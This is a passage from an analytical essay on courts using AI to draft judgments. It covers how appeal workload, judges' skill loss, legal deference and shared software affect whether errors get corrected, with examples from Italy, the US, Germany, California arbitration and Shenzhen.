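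The best evidence that workload changes what appeal judges do comes from before courts had such software. In 2002 the US Justice Department sped up its internal immigration appeals, and many more people who lost them went on to the federal appeal courts. Most of the increase fell on two courts, the Second Circuit, based in New York, and the Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examined how these two courts handled civil appeals unrelated to immigration, and found that they began to reverse trial courts' decisions less often.

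Huang was right to look at civil cases, because a fall in reversals among the immigration cases could have meant only that weaker appeals were arriving. The surge in immigration appeals gave no obvious reason for civil judgments to become more correct in just those two regions. A fall in reversals does not prove that more errors survived, since busy judges might also have stopped reversing some judgments that were right. But the study makes it hard to maintain that an appeal court examines each case as closely when it has more cases to hear. Automation in lower courts could weaken appeals in the same way. If software lets a lower court issue five times as many decisions, the number of appeals may rise too, and people whose cases never involved a machine may get a less careful hearing.

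### Losing the ability to check

Giving judges more time to review a machine's decision will not help if they no longer know how to find its mistakes. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), a report of Lord Sales's November speech, gives his account of how lawyers learn to do this. A junior lawyer reads 50 cases and develops a sense of which ones matter, then drafts a note and watches someone more experienced critique it. Sorting through documents teaches the junior that facts emerge untidily. If software does this work, the firm saves money now but later lacks people who can supervise the software.

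Sales thinks the judiciary faces the same problem. If judges stop researching, analysing and writing, he said, their "critical faculties will atrophy". Courts would then require a human to check each AI-generated judgment while removing the training needed to check it, which he called unsustainable. His suggestion that some lawyers should train without AI follows from this.

In England and Wales, the loss of practice would begin before anyone became a judge, because the courts recruit judges mainly from experienced lawyers. Today's judges learned to draft without AI. A lawyer who starts in 2026 may not become a judge until the 2040s, so the effect on new judges could take decades to appear. By then, few people might remember how checking used to work. Serving judges could lose practice more quickly.

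Some evidence from medicine suggests that people who work with software can lose their own skills very quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations performed without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. It also concerns a visual skill, and the ability to read a contract or weigh a witness's account may decay more slowly. Still, the doctors were experienced specialists, and the change appeared within months.

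Skill loss is also hard for a court to notice from its own records. As judges get worse at spotting errors, they approve a larger share of the software's decisions, so the software appears to have improved.

### Judges who ignored the software

Bail decisions in the United States are a test of whether judges follow software. Many courts give the judge a risk score, a prediction of whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence if released. The judge can disregard it.

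In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Even these changes eroded over time as judges returned to their previous habits. If automation bias were as strong as some warnings imply, judges should have come to follow the scores more closely over time.

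In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) similarly found that seeing a risk assessment had little overall effect on a judge's decisions. The trial, reported in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the assessment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, concludes that they have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It reports high rates of override and little evidence on when overrides improve the result.

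Judges are therefore capable of ignoring a machine, and the presence of software alone is not enough reason to predict routine approval. It is less clear how far this applies to draft judgments.

The risk scores were not very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on how well they ranked defendants by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most tools in use rely on older statistical methods and a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge in the courtroom also sees things that are not in the tool's data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and can reasonably think they justify a different answer. The judge may also give weight to things that should not matter, such as the defendant's manner. Software that processes the whole file and answers each party's arguments leaves the judge with fewer such reasons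 to disagree.

Rejecting a complete draft judgment also takes more work than ignoring a risk score. A judge has one bail decision to make with or without the score, but rejecting a draft means writing another judgment, while approving it takes only a signature. So the same judge might override scores freely but approve drafts to get through the day's list, rather than because of any special trust in software.

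The Kentucky result may even support part of the concern. Stevenson's judges went back to habits they had formed before they had the scores, and those habits kept them from following the scores too closely. A judge who has spent ten years signing machine drafts would instead be in the habit of following the machine.

No judge in these courtroom studies received a full draft judgment with reasons, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi exclude document generation from their review. A prediction about how judges treat drafts therefore has to combine evidence on how judges use scores with evidence on wrong verdicts from people who aren't judges. It seems likely that a busy judge with a fluent draft will follow it more often than bail judges follow scores, but any estimate of how much more often would be a guess.

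### What if the machine is usually right?

Following the machine may not be a failing, although the discussion so far assumes it is. Vos warns against illogically holding AI to a different standard from people. If the software is more accurate than the reviewer, deferring to it will lead the reviewer to get more cases right.

Suppose software issues 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A conscientious reviewer reads them all and overturns 90, of which 30 were wrong and 60 were right. Twenty of the original errors remain and the reviewer has added 60 new ones, so 80 decisions are now wrong, compared with 50 if the reviewer had approved everything.

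The reviewer in this example is not obviously bad, detecting 60% of the errors and wrongly overturning only about 6% of the right decisions. But 950 decisions are right and only 50 are wrong, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides produces many new errors. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are correct, and here only a third are.

Whether the same reviewer helps depends on how good the software is:

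| Wrong decisions per 1,000 before review | Errors the reviewer misses | New errors the reviewer adds | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| 50 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 | 40 | 57 | 97 |
| 200 | 80 | 51 | 131 |

This reviewer does more good than harm only if the software is wrong in more than about 95 of every 1,000 cases. As the software improves, a reviewer has to become more reliable to avoid making things worse.

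Real judges may resemble this reviewer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to estimate how accurate the overrides were. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to use relevant information it lacked, and they reacted less strongly to striking events.

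The problem extends beyond bail. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was the better of the two, but the combination usually outperformed both when the person was better.

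But software does not always make better decisions than judges. Imai and colleagues reanalysed the Dane County trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the algorithm's recommendations alone generally performed worse than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge had seen its advice. So whether a judge should defer depends on the particular judge and software, and a court has to find out which decides better before it relies on either.

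Software's accuracy is harder to measure for judgments than for bail. Researchers can eventually check a bail prediction against whether the released defendant returned to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focused on risk scores partly for this reason, noting that the correctness of a legal opinion or the right award of damages is intrinsically difficult to measure. For most judgments, the closest substitute for an observable outcome is a careful decision by another judge who has not seen the machine's answer. A court that wants to claim its software is wrong only 50 times in 1,000 must therefore keep some judges who can decide cases independently, and it must repeat the test with them as the law and the city's records change. Such a test can justify trusting the software, but the court would still need the independent scrutiny that the test depends on.

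The objection is also weaker against appeals than against sign-off. The reviewer in the example reads all 1,000 decisions, including the 950 right ones, while an appeal judge reads only those that a party challenges. Suppose that 25 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 100 of the people who rightly lost. With the same rates as before, the judge corrects 15 errors and adds about six, which leaves 41 wrong decisions instead of 50. A judge who would do harm by reviewing every decision therefore does some good on appeal, because the cases that parties choose to challenge contain a much higher share of errors. The benefit disappears if people with wrong decisions are no more likely to appeal than anyone else, which could happen if the software's reasons are persuasive enough to convince them too.

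Counting errors one at a time also hides the fact that software repeats them. If 50 human judges each make a mistake, the mistakes will probably differ. A program that confuses the two Mill Lanes will do so in every claim that involves the inspector's log, so all 50 wrong decisions could affect people who drove down the same road. The errors would also continue until somebody corrected the data.

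One successful check is then worth much more than one corrected decision, provided the court traces the error to its source. Suppose a reviewer has only a 5% chance of noticing the mix-up in each case. Over 50 cases, the chance of noticing it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A reviewer who adds a few scattered errors but exposes a fault like this may still reduce the total number of errors over a year. This calculation assumes that each case offers an independent chance to notice the mix-up. If the reviewer always reads the draft and never the log, reviewing more cases doesn't make the mix-up more likely to be found.

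An appeal also gives people things that an accuracy rate doesn't measure. Someone may accept that the software applied the existing law correctly but argue that a higher court should change it. A program that perfectly reproduces past decisions will always reject that argument and be scored as correct. Or the person may raise a point that doesn't affect the result but deserves an answer from someone who has considered it. An appeal judge who approves decisions without reading them denies people both, even when the decisions are correct. If the judge opened the log, Mrs Pell might still lose, because a second log might show that the inspector had also visited her Mill Lane. But the judgment could then tell her which road each log was about.

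## How far appeal courts defer by rule

Even an appeal judge who opens the inspector's log may be bound by legal deference, the weight that the law requires an appeal court to give to the earlier decision. Unlike automation bias, which leads a judge to miss an error or explain it away, deference can leave a judge without the power to correct an error they see clearly. Courts developed these rules for first-instance decisions made by people, and the reasons for them may not hold when software has written the draft.

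### Law, fact and discretion

American federal courts apply a different standard of review to each kind of question. Suppose Mrs Pell had lost a full trial in such a court and appealed.

She might argue that the first judge misunderstood the law, for instance by holding that a city has to inspect its roads only once a year. The appeal court gives that question fresh review, which means it decides for itself what the law requires. It does not have to give the first judge's answer any weight, because a legal rule should mean the same thing in every courtroom.

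Whether the inspector visited her Mill Lane is a question of fact. Under Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeal court may set aside a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous". The Supreme Court, in an opinion reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, said the appeal court must have a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed", so it cannot set aside a finding just because it thinks the judge was probably wrong.

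Other decisions have no single right answer. If Mrs Pell asks for two more weeks to find a witness and the judge refuses, the appeal court asks only whether the refusal was within the range of reasonable choices. Another judge might have granted the extra time, and the appeal court would have upheld that decision too.

Some appeal courts outside the United States also defer to findings of fact. Section 529 of Germany's code of civil procedure, for example, binds an appeal court to the first court's findings unless specific indications cast doubt on them.

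Deference can greatly reduce the number of errors that appeals correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, an appeal judge who was free to decide anew corrected 15 errors and added about six, leaving 41 wrong decisions. Suppose the judge may now intervene only when firmly convinced that a decision is wrong, and is convinced about six of those 15 errors and one of the six sound decisions. That leaves 45 wrong decisions. Nine people lose even though the judge who heard their appeal thinks they were right, while five people keep judgments that the judge would have wrongly taken away. Deference makes more sense when the first decisions are good, and courts have traditionally had reasons to think they are.

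### Why the trial judge's findings get extra weight

The standard statement of those reasons is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). In 1975 a small city in North Carolina was hiring a recreation director. A committee of four men and one woman interviewed eight applicants, and the men chose Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old with a new degree in physical education. The woman, Auddie Boone, voted for Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher and the only woman to apply. Anderson sued for sex discrimination and won after a two-day trial. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, reversed the judgment, and the Supreme Court held that the reversal was wrong.

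One dispute was over which applicant was better qualified. The evidence about their backgrounds was essentially undisputed, but the courts read the job differently. The trial judge thought the director would run many kinds of activity for people of all ages, which favoured Anderson's broader experience. The Fourth Circuit thought the job was mainly about athletics, which favoured Kincaid. The Supreme Court found neither reading implausible and would have been inclined to let either stand if a trial judge had adopted it.

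In some cases, an appeal court would uphold either of two opposite findings on the same evidence, so whoever makes the first finding effectively decides the case. If a judge signs whatever the software proposes, the appeal court ends up deferring to the software's choice between two plausible readings of the evidence.

The other dispute was whether the committee had asked Kincaid, as it had asked Anderson, how his spouse felt about his applying. Boone testified that she had made a "comment" to Kincaid about his new bride. The trial judge took this as a joke, made out of annoyance that only Anderson had faced the question. The Fourth Circuit read the transcript and concluded that Kincaid had faced it too. The Supreme Court pointed out that Boone's tone of voice, which the transcript could not convey, might have settled the matter.

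The best-known reason for deference is that the trial judge heard the witnesses. The Court added that trial judges become expert at finding facts through constant practice. It also thought that repeating their work on appeal would take a huge amount of work and add very little accuracy, and that parties who have worked to persuade one judge should not have to persuade three more. Cases have to end at some point, and the Court wanted the facts to be settled mainly at trial.

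### Which reasons survive when the first reader is a machine

Software that reads only documents has Boone's words without her tone, as the Fourth Circuit did, so it has no advantage over an appeal judge who reads the same transcript. A judge who heard the witnesses and then used software to draft the findings does have an advantage, but it helps only if the judge's impressions of the witnesses reach the judgment. A draft based on the transcript might treat Boone's joke as a serious question, and if the judge signs it without correcting it, the judgment loses the advantage that deference is meant to respect.

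Appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because of their experience, assuming without a test that long practice has taught them something. A judge's signature on a program's output isn't enough to extend that assumption to the program, because the judge's expertise didn't produce the findings. A program may have processed more small claims than any judge will see in a career, and if an audit showed that it found facts more accurately than appeal judges do, a court would have a decent reason to give its findings weight. That reason would depend on test results for the particular program and type of case.

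The argument that deference saves resources applies only partly to machine-issued decisions. Three appeal judges take as long to reread a file whether a machine or a person decided the case. But the Supreme Court was concerned about repeating a trial judge's work. If no judge has yet worked through the evidence, a careful reading on appeal repeats no one's work and is much more likely to find something new. The money the court saved at first instance could also pay for some of that reading.

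Of the reasons for deference, the need to bring a case to an end is weakened least when a machine issues the first decision. The city in Mrs Pell's case has the same interest in closing its file whether a person or a machine wrote the judgment. But that interest is a reason to limit the number of hearings, regardless of how reliable the first decision was. A legal system could satisfy it by giving her one complete hearing before a human judge and allowing no appeal after that.

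A losing party might therefore want a simpler rule, under which appeal courts defer to findings about witnesses and decide anew whatever rests on documents. Justice Harry Blackmun left room for such a rule in his separate opinion in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*. He agreed that Anderson should win but declined to endorse the majority's statement that the same deference applies to findings based wholly on documents. He had taken roughly the opposite view as a judge on a lower court. Later in 1985, an amendment to Rule 52(a) expressly extended the clear-error standard to findings based on documents, so a litigant in federal court can't escape deference today just by showing that the first judge heard no witnesses.

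### From a lawyer's draft to a machine's draft

*Anderson* is also the closest precedent for a judge who signs someone else's text. After the trial, the judge issued a short memorandum announcing that Anderson had won and giving the main reasons, and asked Anderson's lawyer to draft detailed findings to match. The lawyer sent a long draft, the city objected in detail, the lawyer replied, and the judge then issued the final findings. The Fourth Circuit had repeatedly condemned the practice of leaving the winner to write the findings, and thought the practice justified a closer look at the case.

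The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that even findings copied word for word from the winning party are the court's own, so an appeal court may overturn them only for clear error. It still criticised judges who copy findings this way, particularly when the findings are bare conclusions without references to the evidence.

If that rule covers a lawyer's draft, there is a good argument that it should cover a machine's. Anderson's lawyer was working for one side, while court software has no client and should at least be less partisan. Appeal courts also don't ask how much of a judgment a clerk wrote. A special rule for software would require them to investigate how judges work in private. It would also penalize honesty, because judges who admitted using a program would lose deference that they could have kept by saying nothing.

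Heavy workloads also support deference. Alexi's *Can a judge reverse a finding made by the successful litigant*, a page from a legal research company, quotes a 1986 decision in which a federal appeal court observed that overburdened trial judges often have to rely on findings prepared by the winner. The court read *Anderson* as protecting those findings. The trial judge in that case had carefully checked and corrected the draft, although nearly three years after hearing the evidence. If appeal courts defer even after a delay in which a judge could forget most of what the witnesses were like, it seems odd for them not to defer to a judge who checks a machine's draft the next morning.

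The argument against extending the rule starts with what the judge in Anderson did. The judge decided the case before asking for a draft, and the losing side attacked the draft before it became a judgment. The findings the judge issued differed considerably from the lawyer's in organisation and content. Given these facts, the Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions".

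A typical sign-off has none of these features. The software proposes an outcome before the judge decides, the parties do not see the draft, and the judge can sign it unchanged. If an appeal court applied *Anderson* to such a judgment, the facts that made the rule reasonable would be missing.

A lawyer's bias can even be a kind of protection, because a judge who gets a draft from Anderson's lawyer knows which side wrote it and has an opponent to point out the weak parts. A judge who gets a program's draft has neither safeguard, and automation bias may make the judge even less suspicious. The lawyer also has a professional duty not to mislead the court and risks a penalty for inventing a case.

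A more basic objection is that finding facts is the judge's job. In *Memorandum from Hall to Liebman*, a legal memo on judges who adopt a party's findings, Hall argues that a judge should not abandon this task to a lawyer. The argument builds on a line from a 1942 appeal judgment, "To ascertain the facts is not a mechanical act". Read literally, the line would rule out software too. But judges have long accepted help with drafting, so the principle has to depend on whether the judge formed a view of the evidence, which the finished judgment may not reveal.

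It makes sense, then, to extend *Anderson* to a judge who writes down the outcome and main reasons before opening the software. That is close to the facts of the 1985 case, and the program plays a smaller part than the lawyer did. Extending the rule to a draft that the judge received first and signed unchanged is much harder to justify. An American appeal court might well do so anyway, because the majority's broad statement covers text that a judge adopts word for word, and the court will seldom know whether the judge decided before seeing the draft.

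Deference would not always defeat Mrs Pell. *Anderson* allows an appeal court to find clear error where a document contradicts the finding, and a log that plainly names the other Mill Lane should be enough once somebody shows it to the judge. It would be harder for her if the log recorded only "Mill Lane, by the school" and both lanes had a school. Both readings would then be plausible, and the appeal judge might think hers was better but still have to uphold the judgment.

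### Judgments with a chatbot's words left in

Parties rarely learn how a judge used software, but a few have found traces of it. The Oristano judgment contained a chatbot's reply offering to write a paragraph of reasons in the style of a judgment, "consistent with the approach you want to adopt". The losing company's lawyers spotted it when they read the ruling, according to RMF24, a Polish broadcaster that relied on an Italian newspaper. They appealed at once, alleging an obvious abuse.

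Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza* reports that in July 2026 the appeal court in Cagliari rejected a challenge to a judgment over the use of AI, for lack of proof that the decision had been delegated to it. The court's president, Massimo Orlando, told L'Unione Sarda (*L'AI indossa la toga*) that AI works like a human assistant, only much faster, and that the judge must check its work as critically as an assistant's.

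The chatbot's phrase "the approach you want to adopt" gives the court some support, because it suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach and wanted help with the wording. La Verità's *Giudice usa l’Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* cites legal commentators who distinguish asking a program to put a finished conclusion more clearly from asking it who is right. But the phrase would also fit a judge who had picked a winner quickly and left the program to find the reasons. In that case a person made the decision, but the written reasons do not explain how, so an appeal that relied on them would not be reviewing how the judge decided.

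A tax court in Palermo made a similar mistake in a judgment filed in February 2026. Between the facts and the reasons, the judgment includes a chatbot's message that it had removed repetitions and that the tidied version was ready to insert. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive* argues that the leftover message shows nobody reread the judgment, and that using the tool was not the problem, since Italian law allows some use.

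That is a better inference than delegation, and it is compatible with the Cagliari ruling, because a judge can decide a case personally and then fail to read the text that explains the decision. Italy's law 132 of 2025 reserves the interpretation of the law, the assessment of evidence and the decision itself to the judge, so a litigant who relies on it has to prove how the judge actually reached the decision. Attacking the written reasons may be easier. Sanlorenzo, writing on the discipline of Italian judges, lists merely apparent reasoning among the faults that improper use of AI could involve, and a litigant can try to show that from the judgment and the file.

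The Italian bar association ANF objects that courts punish lawyers for careless use of AI and forgive judges. The complaint has some force, but the cases differ somewhat. La Verità's example of a punished lawyer involves invented rulings of the country's highest court, while nobody reported invented law in the Oristano judgment.

The company has appealed to the highest court, the Court of Cassation. In an unrelated case from Catania, parties asked the court to refer the risks of AI drafting to its most authoritative panel. Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi* reports that in October 2026 the judges postponed the case to join it with a related one. They took no position on AI and did not find that anyone had used it.

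### Invented cases in American rulings

The losing party did better in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia case. A trial court refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce, in an order that relied on cases that did not exist. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, so the judge had signed a party's text, as in *Anderson*, but with no sign of the same care. The woman pointed out the false citations on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and sent the case back. The ruling did not overturn the divorce decree itself, although the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, describes it that way.

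The woman in the Georgia appeal did not have to prove who or what had written the order. She relied on a mistake in the text, and anyone could check whether a cited case existed. The appeal court also owes the trial judge no deference on what the law means. The company in Cagliari, by contrast, relied on how the judge had produced the text, which it could not prove.

In 2025, two federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, withdrew rulings before an appeal court had to consider them. The ABA Journal reports that litigants had pointed out errors in the rulings, including allegations nobody had made, misstated outcomes of earlier cases and invented quotations. In Mississippi, the state's lawyers raised the problem after the judge temporarily blocked a state law. Both judges later told a US senator that someone on their staff had used a chatbot and that the draft had gone out before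 the usual checks.

Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told the magazine he thinks such errors are worse than a lawyer's because "when judges do it, it becomes the law." A court can strike out a lawyer's false citation before it affects anybody, but a judge's order has to be obeyed until someone gets it changed, and other lawyers may cite it in the meantime.

A litigant is unlikely to succeed by suing the judge instead of appealing. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), the Nevada immunity case, the litigant argued that a judge who hands over the whole decision is no longer performing a judicial act and has stepped outside her jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware reports that the federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments because issuing a decision in a pending case is an ordinary part of a judge's work. She did not decide whether the allegation was true. The law professor Eugene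 Volokh notes that the litigant can still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint. Immunity therefore makes the appeal more important. If the appeal fails because the court defers to the findings as the judge's own, the litigant may have no other way to get the facts re-examined.

### Errors that leave no trace

In Oristano, Georgia, Mississippi and New Jersey, the parties, rather than the judge who issued the ruling, noticed the defect. They had a strong motive to read closely, and doing so was enough to reveal defects of this kind. A chatbot's offer of help is plainly out of place in the middle of a judgment. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute, and a party knows whether it made an allegation that the judge attributes to it.

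The mix-up over Mill Lane leaves no such sign in the judgment. Mrs Pell can find it only by getting the log and comparing it with a map, which she won't do unless she already suspects a mistake.

An appeal court considers errors of law afresh, such as reliance on an invented case, but it defers to findings of fact, such as the wrong road, unless the evidence clearly contradicts them. The errors that are easiest to notice are therefore also the easiest to overturn. Software that checks citations will probably make invented cases rarer, but it won't catch a misread log.

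The known cases are a poor guide to how common machine errors are, because they come from judgments in which somebody forgot to delete a sentence or check a citation. A judge who copied a chatbot's paragraph but deleted its greeting would not appear among them. If such reports become less frequent, judges may be checking more carefully, or they may only be getting better at removing signs that they used a chatbot.

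### Payment orders that carry no weight once someone objects

Germany has automated a court procedure on a large scale, but its courts do not defer to the result in a contested case. A creditor with a money claim can apply for a payment order (*Mahnbescheid*), usually online. The code of civil procedure allows a machine to process the application, and the resulting order needs no signature. Software checks whether the form is complete and consistent. It does not examine whether the debt exists, and the order must include a notice of this to the debtor.

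The debtor has two weeks from delivery of the payment order to pay or object, and doesn't have to give reasons for objecting. A later objection still counts if the court has not yet taken the next step. Once the debtor objects, either side can ask for the case to go to ordinary proceedings, where the creditor has to set out the claim and prove any disputed facts before a judge. The judge gives the payment order no weight as evidence, because nobody has yet decided anything about the claim.

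If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order (*Vollstreckungsbescheid*), which has the force of a default judgment. The debtor then has another two weeks to object, which brings the case before a judge. If the debtor misses this second deadline, the order normally becomes final, even if the money was never owed.

German courts receive several million applications a year, and probably about one in ten debtors objects. At that rate, judges have to deal with at most about 100 of every 1,000 orders. This saves them a great deal of work without requiring them to claim that they have read the other 900 files.

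Many debtors don't object because they owe the money, but others may be ill, may have moved house or may not understand the letter. The low objection rate therefore does not show that 90% of the claims are sound, just as a high approval rate does not show that a court's drafts are good. The procedure relies on the debtor, rather than a judge, to spot a bad claim, and a debtor who misses both deadlines can lose without any human having examined the claim.

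Anyone who does object, though, has stronger protection than in an ordinary appeal. Under such a procedure, Mrs Pell could apply for an order against the city for her £600, and the city could stop the order by returning a form. A judge would then hear both sides about the log, and neither would have to prove that a machine had made a mistake.

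## When the first judge and the appeal judge rely on the same AI

A fresh hearing helps Mrs Pell only if the second judge can notice what the software got wrong. If that judge prepares with the same software, or with another program that misreads the inspector's log in the same way, Mrs Pell may lose the appeal because of the same mistake.

### How many errors survive two reviews

Suppose software drafts 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. The first judge catches half the errors before signing, which leaves 50. Assume for simplicity that all 50 people with wrong decisions appeal and that neither judge ever rejects a sound decision. The appeal judge is equally good and would also catch 50 of the 100 errors if all of them reached the appeal court.

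How many of the remaining 50 errors survive the appeal depends on whether the two judges miss the same ones. If their misses are independent, an error that got past the first judge is no more likely than any other to get past the second, so the appeal judge catches half of the 50 and 25 survive. If the appeal judge misses exactly what the first judge missed, all 50 survive.

A simple formula covers the cases in between:

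errors that survive = 25 + 25ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they coincide. It can also be negative, and at −1 the appeal judge catches exactly the errors the first judge missed, so no error gets past both. Two mediocre reviewers who miss different errors can therefore protect people better than two good reviewers who miss the same ones.

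An auditor who tested each judge separately would find a detection rate of 50% for both, whatever the value of ρ. To measure the overlap, the auditor would have to give both judges the same wrong drafts and count how many both judges missed.

Two people's mistakes are never quite independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 50 out of 100 errors are easy to see and each judge catches 80% of those, while the other 50 are hard and each judge catches 20%. Each judge catches half overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 25 errors. Instead, even if they never speak to each other, both miss 2 easy errors and 32 hard ones, for a total of 34. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) found a similar pattern in software. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of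 one program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

The right baseline for judges who share an AI tool is therefore a figure like 34. The worry is that sharing the tool raises the number towards 50.

### What Learned Hand does in Los Angeles

Judges in the Los Angeles pilot upload the documents filed with a motion, which is a request for a ruling. Learned Hand's program then organises the record, researches and analyses the law, writes a draft and verifies the citations, according to the company's March 2026 announcement. The Los Angeles Times reports that the motions include requests for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide a case without a trial, and requests to approve class-action settlements. According to CalMatters, the program runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

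California judges often publish tentative rulings shortly before a hearing, which gives the losing party a chance to challenge the draft before it takes effect. Mrs Pell had no such chance, because a judge signed a draft she had never seen. But the party may not know that a program wrote the draft. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who edits the draft, as the court requires, probably doesn't have to disclose that AI was used.

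It is hard to tell how far the pilot has gone. In the March announcement, David Slayton, the court's chief executive, limited the use of AI to "administrative or research support". In May he told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys also used the tool to help draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said the tests used motions judges had already decided, and that the court was months or even years away from putting such a tool into operation, but the contract allows tests on live cases. If the spokesperson's account is complete, no litigant in Los Angeles has yet lost a motion because of the program.

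Each draft contains links to its sources, and Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, says a process called Deep Verify checks every sentence. That should make invented cases easy to catch, but it would help Mrs Pell less, because the sentence about the inspection would link to a real log, but for the wrong road.

No figures appear to have been published on how often the Los Angeles judges change a draft. CalMatters reported in May that the company tests its program for accuracy and bias but had not published any results. The judges must edit every draft, so the approval rate is also useless, because no draft goes through unchanged even if they correct only punctuation. It would be more useful to count the drafts whose outcome the judge reversed.

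Nearby Riverside County keeps the tool further from the decision. Seven of the court's attorneys are trying it, mainly for research memos, and the court's chief executive says they do not use it to draft tentative rulings. A judge could still pick up an error from a memo, but at least an attorney with a reason to question the memo would have handled it first.

### The AI arbitrator

Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* explains that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for small construction disputes takes only cases without live witnesses or complex issues. Both parties have to agree to use it, and they can check its work before it proposes a result.

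According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, each side submits its claims and evidence, the program summarises them, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate. The program then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award. Mayer Brown's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* (2025) states that the arbitrator may revise the outcome as well as the reasoning. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* also describes a step in which the parties can edit the program's analysis of the case, so the arbitrator sees their feedback too.

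This design is better than a private sign-off because the parties know their own dispute and read the summary before anyone has proposed a winner. But an accurate summary can still mislead. If Mrs Pell's claim went through this process, the summary would report the city's case that an inspector had checked Mill Lane, and she would have to confirm that the city had argued this. The step is good at catching where the program misstated a party's argument, but much worse at catching where it accepted a party's claim too readily.

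The human arbitrator reads the program's analysis first, which is the order that made participants less accurate in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues. The American Arbitration Association trained the program on its own past construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. If earlier arbitrators tended to undervalue some kind of evidence, the program may have learned to do the same, and a human arbitrator from the same profession may see nothing odd in it.

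American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator's evident bias. A misread document is not normally enough, so the arbitrator's review is usually the only chance to correct that kind of error. In the example of 100 wrong drafts, an arbitrator who caught half would leave 50 errors in place.

The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time to resolution. The time saving covers the whole case, so it does not show how long an arbitrator spends on a draft. As in Los Angeles, no known published figures show how often the reviewer changes the result. Akin Gump reports that the association plans to extend the service to other industries and to larger claims, where those figures would matter even more.

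### A court in Shenzhen that also hears appeals

In June 2024 the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, in southern China, launched an AI system that assists judges from the filing of a case to the drafting of the judgment. Like other intermediate courts in China, it tries some cases itself and hears appeals from the district courts below it.

*How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes the court's process, in which the judge decides the outcome and a language model then writes reasons to support it. This order protects the judge from anchoring on an outcome proposed by a machine. But the judge may still have decided carelessly, and an appeal judge would find that harder to notice in the model's polished reasons than in the thin reasons a careless judge would write.

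A Chinese appeal court in a civil case examines both the facts and the law that bear on the appeal, without the limits that American law places on Mrs Pell's appeal. Its judgment is normally final. The Supreme People's Court also told courts in 2022 that they may use AI's output only for reference and that judges must make the decisions. Under these rules, a litigant in Shenzhen should get a full second review by a person. But if the district court and the appeal court used the same model to organise the file, both judges might rely on the same reading of the evidence.

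Some Chinese courts have software that discourages disagreement more directly. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) describes tools that compare a judgment with the results in similar cases and flag the outliers. These warnings can catch a careless or corrupt judge. But a judge who corrects an error that everyone else has been making is also an outlier, and has to explain the departure while colleagues who repeat the error do not.

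### AI in appeal judges' chambers

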